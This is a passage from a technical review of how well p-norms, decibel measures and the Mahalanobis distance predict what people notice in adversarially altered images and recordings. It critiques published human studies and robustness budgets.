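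The large budgets are a more serious problem. The ∞-norm limit of 0.1 is about three times the now usual 8/255, and the Euclidean distance of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's 0.5. Sharif and colleagues took 0.1 from earlier work, but they found no accepted upper limit for imperceptible Euclidean changes and settled on 6 by trial. They concede that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, but argue that lower thresholds might also stop attacks from fooling the network, which would leave nothing to study.

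Later results weaken that reply. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that set a record for resisting attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but attacks still fooled it on about 26% of the test pictures. Ordinary networks are much easier to fool, so a researcher can lower the budget below 0.1 and still find successful attacks.

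But Bartoldson and colleagues also found that an attack at 8/255 sometimes changes a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. In a small study, they had people examine the attacked pictures that had fooled the record network, and from this they estimated that the label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked pictures. In one example, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse. These changes are also small in Euclidean distance, since an attack at 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 1.74.

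Participants in Sharif's study mislabelled 7 to 9% of untouched CIFAR-10 photographs, because the pictures are tiny and some are hard to recognise. A human error rate of 10% after an attack would therefore be unremarkable unless the attack had caused most of it. Bartoldson and colleagues do attribute it to the attack, but their study is so small that the true share of spoiled labels could well be lower. If their estimate is right, the leaderboard cannot be solved as it stands, because a network that labelled every picture exactly as people do would score about 90% and have its remaining answers counted as errors.

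In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered 224 × 224 photographs of animals within Euclidean budgets of up to 30. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab. The researchers estimated that random changes of this length don't alter people's answers, and changes computed from an ordinary network had hardly any effect either. But when they computed the changes from a network that had been trained on attacked pictures, which made it harder to fool, about 90% of people's answers at a budget of 30 no longer named the original animal.

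Random guessing among nine categories is wrong 89% of the time, so this figure alone could mean only that the pictures had become unreadable. A second experiment makes that unlikely. When Gaziv and colleagues steered the changes towards a category chosen in advance, people picked that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, had no effect on the labels people chose. A change of length 30 can therefore leave the label the same or make most people call a dog a crab, depending on its direction.

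In follow-up experiments, the disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. By contrast, Elsayed and colleagues found that participants generally recovered the original label when they had unlimited time.

A budget of 30 is still large. Spread evenly over the picture, it changes each value by about 20/255, five times the usual limit for ImageNet photographs. The networks that best misled people had trained against Euclidean changes of only 3. The experiment therefore shows that Euclidean length is a poor guide to which changes alter the label, but it does not show that people misread photographs at the budgets in common use. (How soon people notice such changes at all is a separate matter.)

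### When the label changes and the model's answer does not

A successful attack normally changes the model's answer and keeps the human label. Tramèr and colleagues studied the reverse case. Let f(x) be the model's answer to picture x and O(x) the label that people give it. A change from x to x* within the budget ε is an "invariance" adversarial example if

- f(x*) = f(x): the model gives the same answer as before;
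- O(x*) ≠ O(x): people now give a different label, and x* is still clear enough to label;
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε: the change lies within the budget.

The standard test would record the model's answer to x* as a success, because it still matches the old label.

No distance limit works for the picture of the bird, because deleting the bird takes a distance of 16.2 and moving it takes 23. A model required to keep its answer for every change up to 15 may still fail when the bird is moved. Raising the limit to 25 covers the move but also requires the model to answer "bird" for an empty sky. Tramèr and colleagues show that this trade-off arises whenever a picture with a different label is closer to the original than some picture with the same label. They also prove that a distance that avoids this problem would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

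To find real cases, the researchers searched MNIST for the nearest digit of a different class. Given an 8, for example, their program slightly rotated and shifted other digits to find the one that lined up with it most closely, perhaps a 3. For the 0-norm, it then divided the differences between the two images into clusters and applied only some of them. Erasing two short strokes on the left of an 8 is enough to leave a 3. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit on the size of the changes.

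Forty people each labelled 100 digits, 50 of which were unaltered. Everyone who saw them agreed on 98 of the study's 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful only if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit chose the same new label.

| Budget | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
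| 0-norm, about 26 pixels on average for successful changes | 55% | not given |
| ∞-norm, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ∞-norm, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 70% rule is much stricter than asking whether accuracy fell, because people had to agree on what the picture had become. The objection to Sharif's photographs also mostly does not apply to these budgets, because researchers had published models that they claimed could resist attacks on digits at 0.3 and 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues did not run the human study with a Euclidean budget, but changing 26 pixels of a digit gives a Euclidean distance of at most 5.1.

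They then gave the relabelled digits to several models and counted how often each model's answer matched the new human label.

| Model | 0-norm digits | ∞-norm digits, 0.3 | ∞-norm digits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against ∞-norm changes of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against Euclidean changes of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All three models matched people on 99% of untouched digits. On the relabelled ones, the two defended models did worse than the undefended model in every column. The model trained with a Euclidean budget had learned to ignore changes that are small in Euclidean distance, including the few strokes that distinguish one digit from another. The defended models' makers promised robustness only within the budgets used in training. Some of the relabelled digits lie outside those budgets, but the 0% score is a failure within them.

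Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model that had been proved to give the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any attack within an ∞-norm budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same, and on many of these digits the right answer had changed.

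The problem is hard to see on the ordinary test set because it contains few digits like these. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so a model can classify them using features that would fail in a messier collection. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly reliable sign of an 8 in MNIST, and remains so under considerable noise. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the resistant models agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the model with no defence.

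## Euclidean distance and the point at which people notice a change

People usually notice that a photograph has changed well before they would label it differently, so labelling experiments can't show how well Euclidean distance predicts when they will notice a change. Sen and colleagues measured noticing directly, and asked whether any p-norm could predict when a change becomes visible.

### A test that works for every p

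Their hypothesis is that one value of p works for all photographs and all kinds of change. Let x₀ be the original and x an altered version. Then there is a p such that every x₀ has a threshold r(x₀) with the following property:

- if ‖x − x₀‖ₚ < r(x₀), people see x as the same as x₀;
- if ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≥ r(x₀), people notice the difference.

The hypothesis allows the threshold to vary between photographs, so grain can be harder to see in a photograph of grass than in one of sky. Within one photograph, however, every kind of change must become visible at the same p-norm. "People" here means an imaginary observer with the population's median eyesight.

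A single value of p is easy to test, but ruling out p = 2 leaves p = 2.1, p = 3 and infinitely many others. Sen and colleagues got around this with changes in which s values each move by the same amount a, while all the others stay as they were. The p-norm of such a change is

(aᵖ + … + aᵖ)^(1/p) = (s·aᵖ)^(1/p) = a·s^(1/p)

Suppose that two changes to the same photograph each affect s values, and that people start to notice one when a = a₁ and the other when a = a₂. If the hypothesis is true, then a₁·s^(1/p) = a₂·s^(1/p), so a₁ = a₂ whatever the value of p. The same holds for the ∞-norm, which equals a. So if people notice one change at a smaller a than the other, the hypothesis is false for every p above zero and for the ∞-norm.

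The 0-norm does not predict when people notice a change. It counts the changed values, so it stays the same however strong the change is, but people noticed changes to 288 values only once those changes were strong enough.

The formula also predicts that people will notice a change at a smaller a if it affects more values, because s^(1/p) is then larger. This holds for every finite p.

### Three photographs and ten kinds of change

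The photographs were of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all familiar from earlier research on adversarial attacks. Each had 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values between 0 and 255. Eight of the ten changes had the simple form that the test requires:

| Values changed | Where |
|---|---|
| 1 | the red value of the centre pixel, or of a random pixel |
| 288 | the red values of 288 scattered pixels |
| 288 | all three values of 96 scattered pixels |
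| 288 | the red values of 288 pixels around the animal's eyes |
| 288 | all three values in a central rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels |
| 30,603 | all three values in a central square of 101 × 101 pixels |
| 268,203 | the whole picture |

Each press of the arrow key increased a by 1. Values below 128 went up and the others went down, so no value could go past the end of the scale before a reached 128. Changing the whole picture this way made it fade, because dark areas got lighter and light areas got darker. A participant who still saw no change at 128 could give up.

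The other two changes came from real attacks on a network, one using the fast gradient sign method and the other projected gradient descent. For these, each key press added 127.5 to the Euclidean length, and participants could press as many times as they liked. The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Each provided 30 thresholds, one for each combination of photograph and change.

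### What people noticed

In the cat picture, the median participant noticed changes to 288 red values at a = 37 when the values were around the eyes, but only at a = 62 when they were scattered over the picture. Every p-norm predicts the same threshold for both arrangements. If the two sets of thresholds came from the same distribution, a difference this large would occur about once in 100,000 experiments.

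Colour mattered as well as position. On the panda, people noticed 288 scattered red values at 57.5, but needed only 31 when the same number of changes fell on all three values of 96 pixels. (These results rule out p-norms only. A distance that gives some values more weight than others could in principle fit them.)

The second prediction also failed. The median threshold on the panda was 6 for the central square and 9.5 for the whole picture, although the square contains only about a ninth of the values. Fading the whole picture creates no edges, but Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edges stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

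In the macaw picture, for example, the median participant noticed the change from projected gradient descent at a Euclidean length of about 1,049 and the fading of the whole picture at about 4,402. These lengths are 4.1 and 17.3 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in most published budgets. At these thresholds, the fading had moved every pixel value by 8.5 levels out of 255, while the attack had moved them by about 2 levels (root mean square). A Euclidean budget of 1,049 would therefore exclude a lot of fading that the median participant could not see, and a budget of 4,402 would allow the attack to grow to about four times the length at which that participant noticed it.

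The later conference paper, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), gives two examples of the same problem with the usual ∞-norm budget of 8 levels. A network began to call the cat a lynx when the values in the small central rectangle had moved by 20 levels, but people did not notice the change until 35. A defender who prepares only for changes within the budget would ignore attacks between those strengths, which fool the network without being visible. On the panda, people noticed the fast gradient sign attack at 4 levels, so the budget also allows visible changes.

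### Why p = 3 fitted best

No p-norm passed the test, but the 3-norm came closest in the 2019 preprint. The table shows why by expressing four of the panda thresholds in each of four norms.

| Change to the panda | Threshold a | 1-norm | Euclidean | 3-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 scattered red values | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
| 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
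| Central square | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| Whole picture | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
| Largest divided by smallest | | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 9.6 |

People generally notice a smaller change per value when more values change. The ∞-norm does not account for this because it does not depend on how many values change. Euclidean distance does, but it overestimates the effect. The whole picture contains 931 times as many values as the first change in the table, so the threshold would have to fall by a factor of √931, or about 31, for the Euclidean length to stay the same. It fell by a factor of 6. Using the cube root instead of the square root gives a factor of just under 10, which is still too large but much closer.

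Two thresholds agree when p = ln(s₂/s₁) / ln(a₁/a₂), where the second change affects more values than the first. This gives p = 2.1 for the scattered red values and the central square, and 5.8 for the 96 scattered pixels and the whole picture. The number 3 is therefore not special, and a different set of changes would probably have given a different best p.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers put the norms on a common scale. Changing every value in a picture by one level gives a 1-norm of 268,203, a Euclidean length of 518 and an ∞-norm of 1, so the spreads of the three norms can't be compared directly. In the preprint, Sen and colleagues divided each distance by the same norm of the original picture, which is the picture's distance from an all-black one. They then took the standard deviation over all participants and all kinds of change, excluding trials in which people gave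 up.

This scaling favours some norms over others. For a uniform grey picture whose d values all equal 128, the scaled distance is

a·s^(1/p) / (128·d^(1/p)) = (a/128)·(s/d)^(1/p)

If p is small and only a few values change, the last factor is close to zero, so even large differences among such changes add almost nothing to the standard deviation. For the four thresholds in the table, the formula gives standard deviations of 0.031 for the 1-norm, 0.027 for Euclidean distance, 0.021 for the 3-norm and 0.161 for the ∞-norm. By this measure, the 1-norm looks five times better than the ∞-norm, although its largest threshold is 285 times its smallest, compared with 9.6 times for the ∞-norm. The 3-norm ranks first by both the standard deviation and the ratio of largest to smallest threshold.

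The conference paper replaces this ranking with the ratio of the largest threshold to the smallest, which would be 1 for a perfect measure. The ratio needs no scaling because any constant factor cancels.

| Photograph | Euclidean | 3-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 |
| Macaw | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 |

The 3-norm is best on the macaw and the cat, but the ∞-norm is best on the panda. Euclidean distance does much worse than both on all three images. These ratios are far higher than those for the four panda thresholds because they include changes to a single red value, which have a tiny Euclidean length even when they are visible.

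The ratios are rather fragile because participants gave up on about half of the trials with a single red value. The medians leave those trials out, so they describe only the people who said they saw something. As a check, Sen and colleagues counted each failure to notice as an infinitely high threshold and used the first quartile instead of the median. The Euclidean ratios then ranged from 45.9 to 163, and the same norm did best on each photograph. Sen and colleagues also tried three other kinds of measure, including structural similarity, and all had far higher ratios than the 3-norm.

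### How far to trust the thresholds

The conference paper reports the same design, 42 participants and two macaw lengths as the preprint. Its text omits the significance tests and the comparison between the cat's eyes and the scattered dots, so the figures of 37 and 62 come from the preprint. The published table gives the macaw's 1-norm ratio as 499,559, which is probably a misprint, because the thresholds that produce the other ratios in that row (8.5 for the whole picture and 46 for a single red value) give 49,559.

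Three photographs can refute a claim about all photographs. But they are too few to show how large the error typically is, so a fourfold gap in Euclidean length might be unusually large or small.

The procedure may also have made some changes harder to notice than others, because participants had to remember the original unless they stepped back to it. A red speck stands out from the pixels around it, so people can see it without remembering much. To notice that a whole picture has faded slightly, they have to recall how strong its contrast was. If participants had seen the two pictures side by side, they might well have noticed the fading sooner, and the gap between 1,049 and 4,402 would have been smaller. This is less of a problem for the cat, because people could compare both kinds of red speck with their surroundings.

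Because the same people judged every kind of change, a cautious participant would have raised all the thresholds. But the picture eventually changed in every trial, and participants knew it would, so the study couldn't measure how often they would have reported a change that wasn't there. The researchers also shuffled the trials only once and gave everybody the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected some changes more than others. Order alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 37 to 62, though testing a second order would have settled whether it did.

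### Which altered pictures look closest

A distance might misjudge when changes become visible but still rank visible changes well. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) tested how well the 1-norm ranks changes. They showed 20 people ten source pictures from a set of German traffic signs and from CIFAR-10. Each picture came with up to 20 altered versions that a network had misclassified, and participants picked the five that looked closest to the source.

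On average, a participant's choices differed from the group's average choices by 0.73 pictures out of five. The five pictures with the smallest 1-norm differed from the group's average choices by 1.18 pictures. The 1-norm therefore matched the group's choices less closely than a typical participant did.

The 1-norm was still a reasonable guide. Five pictures picked at random from a set of n would differ from the group's choices by 5 − 25/n on average, which is 3.75 for 20 pictures and 2.5 for ten. Salamati and colleagues kept only misclassified versions, so some sets may have been small, which would make a score of 1.18 less impressive. With ten source pictures and no margin of error, the difference between 0.73 and 1.18 is only weak evidence against the 1-norm, and it doesn't directly test Euclidean distance.

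### Detection at fixed budgets

Two studies from 2025 measured how often people detect changes made under commonly used limits on the ∞-norm. For a 224 × 224 pixel picture, a limit of 4/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 6.1, and a limit of 8/255 allows up to 12.2.

The 330 participants in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* saw photographs of birds at this size, one at a time, and said whether each was altered. They first saw two pairs of examples, one with an obvious change at 8/255 and one with a faint change at 1/255. The other study, *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), altered portraits of celebrities so that image generators could not learn to imitate the person shown. Its 26 volunteers saw the original and the altered portrait side by side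 and said which was altered, or that the two were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each budget, for 780 answers per budget.

| | Birds, 330 people | Faces, 26 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures shown at once | one | original and altered version |
| Possible answers | altered, not altered | first, second, both the same |
| Share of items with no change | one in five | none |
| Score on altered items for someone who sees nothing | 0% to 100%, depending on habit | 0% to about 50%, depending on habit |
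| Detected at 4/255 | more than half | 35% |
| Detected at 8/255 | over 80% | 60.8% |
| Detected at 16/255 | not tested | 88.3% |

At 4/255 and 8/255, people who had the original in front of them apparently detected fewer changes than people who did not. This may be because the two studies measured different things. In the bird survey, someone who suspected every picture would be counted as detecting every altered one, and the instructions gave participants reason to be suspicious by warning that some changes would be hard to see. In the face study, anyone who was unsure could answer "both the same", which was always wrong. Noise may also be easier to spot in a small photograph of a bird than in a high-resolution portrait.

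Suspicion alone can't explain the results of the bird survey. All the budgets were mixed together, so people who couldn't see the changes would have answered "altered" equally often at every budget. But participants did poorly at the smallest budgets and detected over 80% of the changes at 8/255, so many of them must have seen the larger changes. Estimating how many requires knowing how often they called untouched birds altered. Participants also saw five versions of each bird, so they could compare versions, which a real inspector could not do.

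Xu and colleagues conclude that portraits altered at 4/255 are indistinguishable from the originals, because 35% correct is close to the 33% expected from random choice among three answers. But this assumes that people who see no difference choose at random, when the honest answer is "both the same". If they all gave that answer, 35% correct would mean that people saw the change in 35% of pairs, but if they chose at random, it would mean that people saw it in only 2 or 3%. The wrong answers would show which happened, because people who are guessing will pick the untouched portrait about as often as the altered one, while people who answer honestly will rarely pick it.

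The z-scores that Xu and colleagues report as further evidence don't help with this, because they are close to direct conversions of the percentages. A score of zero corresponds to 50% correct, and the −0.39 at 4/255 is mostly the same 35% result on a different scale. Their results at 8/255 and 16/255 are more convincing, since both are above the 50% that someone could reach by always choosing one of the two portraits.

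Including some identical pairs would have shown how often people reported a difference that did not exist. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) does this for speech recordings. Each of its 35 listeners judged 30 pairs, nine of which were identical.

How the question is asked can matter as much as the budget. At 16/255, Xu's volunteers picked out 88.3% of the altered pictures when they saw the original alongside, while people who saw single images in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* flagged 42%. The attacks and pictures also differed, so the question does not explain the whole gap, but neither percentage depends on the budget alone.

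### The same question in sound

Researchers who alter recordings to fool speech recognisers usually measure the change in decibels, a logarithmic scale for comparing two intensities. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021) takes the original recording as the reference, so a distortion quieter than the original has a negative value. If intensity means the average squared amplitude, then a change δ to a recording x measures

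10·log₁₀(‖δ‖₂² / ‖x‖₂²) = 20·log₁₀(‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂)

decibels. This is the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the recording, on a logarithmic scale. At −20 decibels, for example, the change is a tenth as long as the recording.

The decibel value has the same weakness for sound as Euclidean distance has for pictures. A loud sound can mask a quieter one at a nearby frequency, so two added noises of equal energy can differ greatly in audibility. *Audio Adversarial Examples* acknowledges that its measure may be imperfect. *Dompteur* (2021), which presents a defence for speech recognisers, uses a related score averaged over short segments of the recording. It calls this score only a rough approximation of perceived quality, so it adds listening tests.

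Attackers can exploit masking by putting the added noise where people are least likely to hear it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), 30 people rated the quality of original and altered recordings, and the researchers excluded three whose ratings were unreliable. The other 27 heard a clear difference between attacks that accounted for the limits of human hearing and attacks that did not, and they normally rated the original higher than either. This shows that where the noise is placed matters, but a strict test of decibels as a measure of what people notice would compare noises of equal energy.

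*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) asked listeners several questions about two versions of an attack designed to keep working in physical surroundings. One version used masking to hide the noise and the other did not.

| Question | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Which recording is the original? (correct answers) | 97% | 89% |
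| Are the two recordings identical? ("different") | 95% | 71% |

When listeners compared the two attacks directly, they judged the masked one less distorted 91% of the time. Even with masking, people could still usually hear the change.

The 89% and the 71% describe the same kind of attack, but neither directly measures how often people heard the change. With lucky guesses removed, 89% correct suggests that people heard it in about 78% of trials. The 71% may also be too high, because it may include people who would have called two identical recordings different.

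## The Mahalanobis distance computed from data

No p-norm fits the thresholds that Sen and colleagues measured, but a distance with unequal weights might. The Mahalanobis distance has such weights, and researchers can compute them from a dataset without testing people. However, there are good reasons to doubt that these weights match human perception.

### The formula

Let δ = x′ − x be the change to an input, and Σ the covariance matrix of the data. The Mahalanobis distance between x and x′ is

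d(x, x′) = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δᵀ is δ written as a row and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 50.5 and that their covariance is 49.5, so they are nearly always bright or dark together. For changes δ₁ and δ₂ to the two pixels, the formula becomes

d² = 0.505δ₁² − 0.99δ₁δ₂ + 0.505δ₂²

The middle term makes the distance smaller when both pixels change in the same direction and larger when they change in opposite directions.

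| Change | Euclidean distance | d² | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels up by √2 | 2 | 1.01 − 1.98 + 1.01 = 0.04 | 0.2 |
| One up by √2, the other down by √2 | 2 | 1.01 + 1.98 + 1.01 = 4 | 2 |

There is an easier way to get the same numbers. The principal components of a dataset are perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently of each other, in the sense of having no covariance. Here one principal component brightens both pixels equally and has a variance of 100. The other brightens one pixel and darkens the other, and has a variance of 1. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 10 for the first direction and 1 for the second, makes the data spread equally in all directions. This is called whitening, and the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance after whitening: 2/10 = 0.2 and 2/1 = 2. With more pixels, a change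 that has components c₁, c₂, … along directions with variances λ₁, λ₂, … has

d² = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + …

All changes with a Mahalanobis distance of 1 form an ellipse around the original. The ellipse extends 10 units in the direction that brightens both pixels and 1 unit in the direction that brightens one and darkens the other. For whole pictures, the shape is an ellipsoid with as many dimensions as there are pixel values. If this distance matched perception, the just-noticeable changes to a picture would all lie on one such ellipsoid, and people would need a change ten times as large to notice both pixels brightening as to notice one brightening and the other darkening.

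### Length of a change and distance from the centre

Researchers use the same name for a second quantity, the distance of a single point x from the average μ of the data:

m(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))

A change can be large when measured by d and still bring the point closer to the centre. Suppose both pixels have an average brightness of 120, and an attacker changes them from (122, 118) to (119, 121).

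| Quantity | Difference used | Mahalanobis value |
|---|---|---|
| Original's distance from the centre | (2, −2) | 2.83 |
| Altered version's distance from the centre | (−1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Length of the change | (−3, 3) | 4.24 |

The change is 4.24 long, but it halves the distance from the centre. By the triangle inequality, m cannot change by more than d, so a tight limit on d also keeps m roughly the same. A limit on m alone allows much larger changes, because the attacker can move the point to the opposite side of the data.

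The length d compares the altered picture with the original, so it could in principle predict whether people can tell the two apart. The distance m doesn't depend on the original, so at best it could predict whether a picture looks odd to someone who has never seen the original. Even for that purpose it has a serious flaw, because m is zero for the average of all the photographs, a blur that looks like none of them. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, lies about √3072 ≈ 55 from that average, since the mean of m² over a dataset equals the number of dimensions.

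### Fine detail

Any picture is a sum of light and dark waves, some broad and some fine. Spatial frequency is the number of waves that fit into one degree of a viewer's field of vision, roughly the width of a fingertip at arm's length. Epifanio, Gutiérrez and Malo (2003) note in *Linear transform for simultaneous diagonalization of covariance and perceptual metric matrix* that the principal components of natural images closely resemble the wave patterns used in JPEG compression. The Mahalanobis distance therefore roughly gives each spatial frequency its own weight.

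Those weights depend on how strongly natural images vary at each frequency. Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, describe natural images as scale-invariant, meaning that their statistics stay about the same as one zooms in or out. If so, the waves between 1 and 2 cycles per degree have the same total variance as those between 2 and 4. Because waves can run in any direction across a picture, the higher band contains four times as many different waves, so each must have a quarter of the variance. In general, the variance of a single wave, or its power, falls as the inverse square of its frequency.

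The standard deviation is then proportional to 1/f, so a wave of fixed strength has a Mahalanobis distance proportional to f. A wave at 16 cycles per degree has eight times the distance of an equally strong one at 2 cycles per degree. If the distance matched perception, people would notice the finer wave at an eighth of the contrast they need to notice the coarser one.

Human contrast sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the faintest contrast a person can see, instead peaks at intermediate frequencies. In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss*, a study of an inherited eye disease, the comparison group of 15 people with normal vision was most sensitive at about 2.2 cycles per degree, where they could see a contrast of about 0.65%, and less sensitive to both broader and finer patterns. *castleCSF*, a model of contrast sensitivity, has the same rise and fall for stationary light and dark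 patterns, and *What is visible across the visual field?* describes the fall at high frequencies as exponential.

The Mahalanobis weights and human sensitivity therefore both rise with frequency until sensitivity peaks. Above that frequency, sensitivity falls while the weights keep rising, and the weights are largest for detail too fine for anyone to see. A Mahalanobis budget would exclude a lot of invisible grain but allow broad changes in shading that are much easier to see.

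The fit is worse for colour. According to *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, sensitivity to red-green and yellow-violet patterns has no such drop at low frequencies. If colour variation in photographs also weakens with frequency, there may be no range in which the weights and the sensitivity both rise with frequency.

A covariance matrix also doesn't account for viewing distance. When a viewer moves twice as far from an image, its spatial frequencies double in cycles per degree, and fine noise may become invisible. But the pixel covariance and the Mahalanobis distance stay the same.

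### The case from efficient coding

The efficient coding hypothesis nevertheless provides a serious reason to expect vision to follow the statistics of natural images. Under this hypothesis, nervous systems have adapted to use their limited resources to carry as much useful information about their surroundings as possible.

Tesileanu and colleagues explain that the best strategy for several nerve channels carrying different features of a scene is to whiten the signal, by amplifying low-variance features more than high-variance ones. This holds when noise enters mainly after amplification and the total strength of the output is limited. If people compared pictures by the Euclidean distance between these whitened signals, they would in effect be using the Mahalanobis distance. Whitening may well explain part of the contrast curve. The drop in sensitivity to broad patterns probably comes from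 inhibition between neighbouring parts of the retina, which researchers have explained using efficient coding.

If the noise is already in the input, amplifying a weak signal amplifies its noise too. The best strategy is then to do the opposite and amplify features more when they vary more. Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014), in *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, predicted this for textures, which the brain analyses at a stage after the retina.

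They first measured how local patterns vary in 724 photographs. After removing the average correlation between pairs of pixels, they converted each patch to black and white and counted the arrangements of pixels in every 2 × 2 window. They then made artificial textures with a controlled amount of each pattern and tested four people, each of whom made 47,520 judgements. Each trial showed, for 120 milliseconds, a strip of texture against random noise or a strip of noise against texture, and the participant said which of four positions the strip was in.

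People were most sensitive to the patterns that varied most in the photographs. Correlations between horizontally or vertically neighbouring pixels ranked highest, then those between diagonal neighbours, then patterns of four pixels, and finally patterns of three. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agreement between variation and sensitivity was 0.987 to 0.999. Any two lists of positive numbers often score quite high on this scale, but randomly rearranged data matched this well at most three times in 10,000.

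Hermundstad and colleagues also tested pairs of patterns together and found that the ellipses of equally noticeable textures followed δᵀΣδ = constant. This formula uses the covariance matrix, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses its inverse. For the two pixels in the worked example, it would give 20 for brightening both and 2 for brightening one while darkening the other, which reverses the Mahalanobis order.

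That application is only an illustration, because the experiment measured textures after removing the pixel correlations that the example relies on. Participants also had to tell textures from noise, which is a different task from spotting a small change to a photograph. But efficient coding can predict either order depending on where the noise arises, so on its own it gives no reason to prefer Σ⁻¹.

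Later work on grayscale textures supports the reversed rule. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* predicts human thresholds from the inverse of the standard deviation in natural images, so greater variation means a lower threshold, not a higher one as under the Mahalanobis distance. Tesileanu and colleagues report that measurements in more than 300 directions matched most of these predictions very well.

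Efficient coding also suggests that sensitivity should depend on the original picture. Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2021), in *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances*, start from models in which vision devotes more of its range to common inputs. For small changes, these models imply

perceived distance / Euclidean distance ≈ p(x)^γ

where p(x) is the probability of the original picture among natural images and γ is a positive number. A change of fixed Euclidean length should therefore be more visible in a more typical picture. Hepburn and colleagues found this pattern in two computed quality scores, which they used as stand-ins for people. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) explains that testing people directly on many pictures and many directions of change is not feasible. The scores do imitate human vision reasonably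 well, but a match between a score and an image model is indirect evidence about people. If the pattern does hold for people, one covariance matrix cannot capture it, because it gives the same change the same length in every picture.

### Ellipsoids that point in different directions

Epifanio and colleagues compared the covariance Σ of images with a model of human vision in order to compress photographs without visible damage. They described perception with a matrix W, so that the squared perceived size of a small change δ is δᵀWδ. The Mahalanobis distance would match perceived size only if W were proportional to Σ⁻¹. The ellipsoids of equal perceived size and of equal Mahalanobis distance would then have the same axes and proportions.

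They report that the two ellipsoids are generally not aligned. Alignment alone would not be enough, because the axis lengths also matter. Their W gives more weight to low frequencies than to high ones, whereas the inverse covariance does the opposite. W also contains terms for masking, in which a disturbance at one frequency hides one at another.

This had practical consequences when they compressed a standard test photograph, "Barbara", to half a bit per pixel with two methods, one that used only covariance and one that used both covariance and W.

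| Method | Peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) | Perceptual error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance alone | 25.87 | 64.17 |
| Covariance and W | 25.07 | 13.91 |

The signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on the Euclidean size of the error, is slightly higher with covariance alone. The perceptual error is much lower with the combined method. But the same vision model supplied both W and the perceptual error, so the combined method was bound to score better on that measure. The researchers also judged the compressed pictures by eye and preferred the combined method, but they ran no formal test with observers.

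W comes from the model, and nobody measured its ellipsoids directly. Epifanio and colleagues fitted the model's main constants to thresholds from their own laboratory, but chose the interactions between frequencies by rule of thumb, guided by earlier work. They also averaged the model's response matrix over many pictures to get a single W. For a new picture, the difference from that average was typically about as large as the average itself (a median ratio of 0.98). They call these differences quite small, which is hard to accept for a matrix meant to apply to every picture. These problems don't justify using the data covariance instead, since the low weight that W gives to fine detail agrees with the measured contrast curves. It would be better to estimate the matrix from observers' responses.

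### A theorem about two distances

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) uses the Mahalanobis distance to explain why small changes fool models. Its simplified setting has two classes of data, with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. A classifier learns μ and Σ from examples and assigns each new input to the more likely class. The classifier's answers depend on the Mahalanobis distance, whereas the attack penalizes the Euclidean length of the change.

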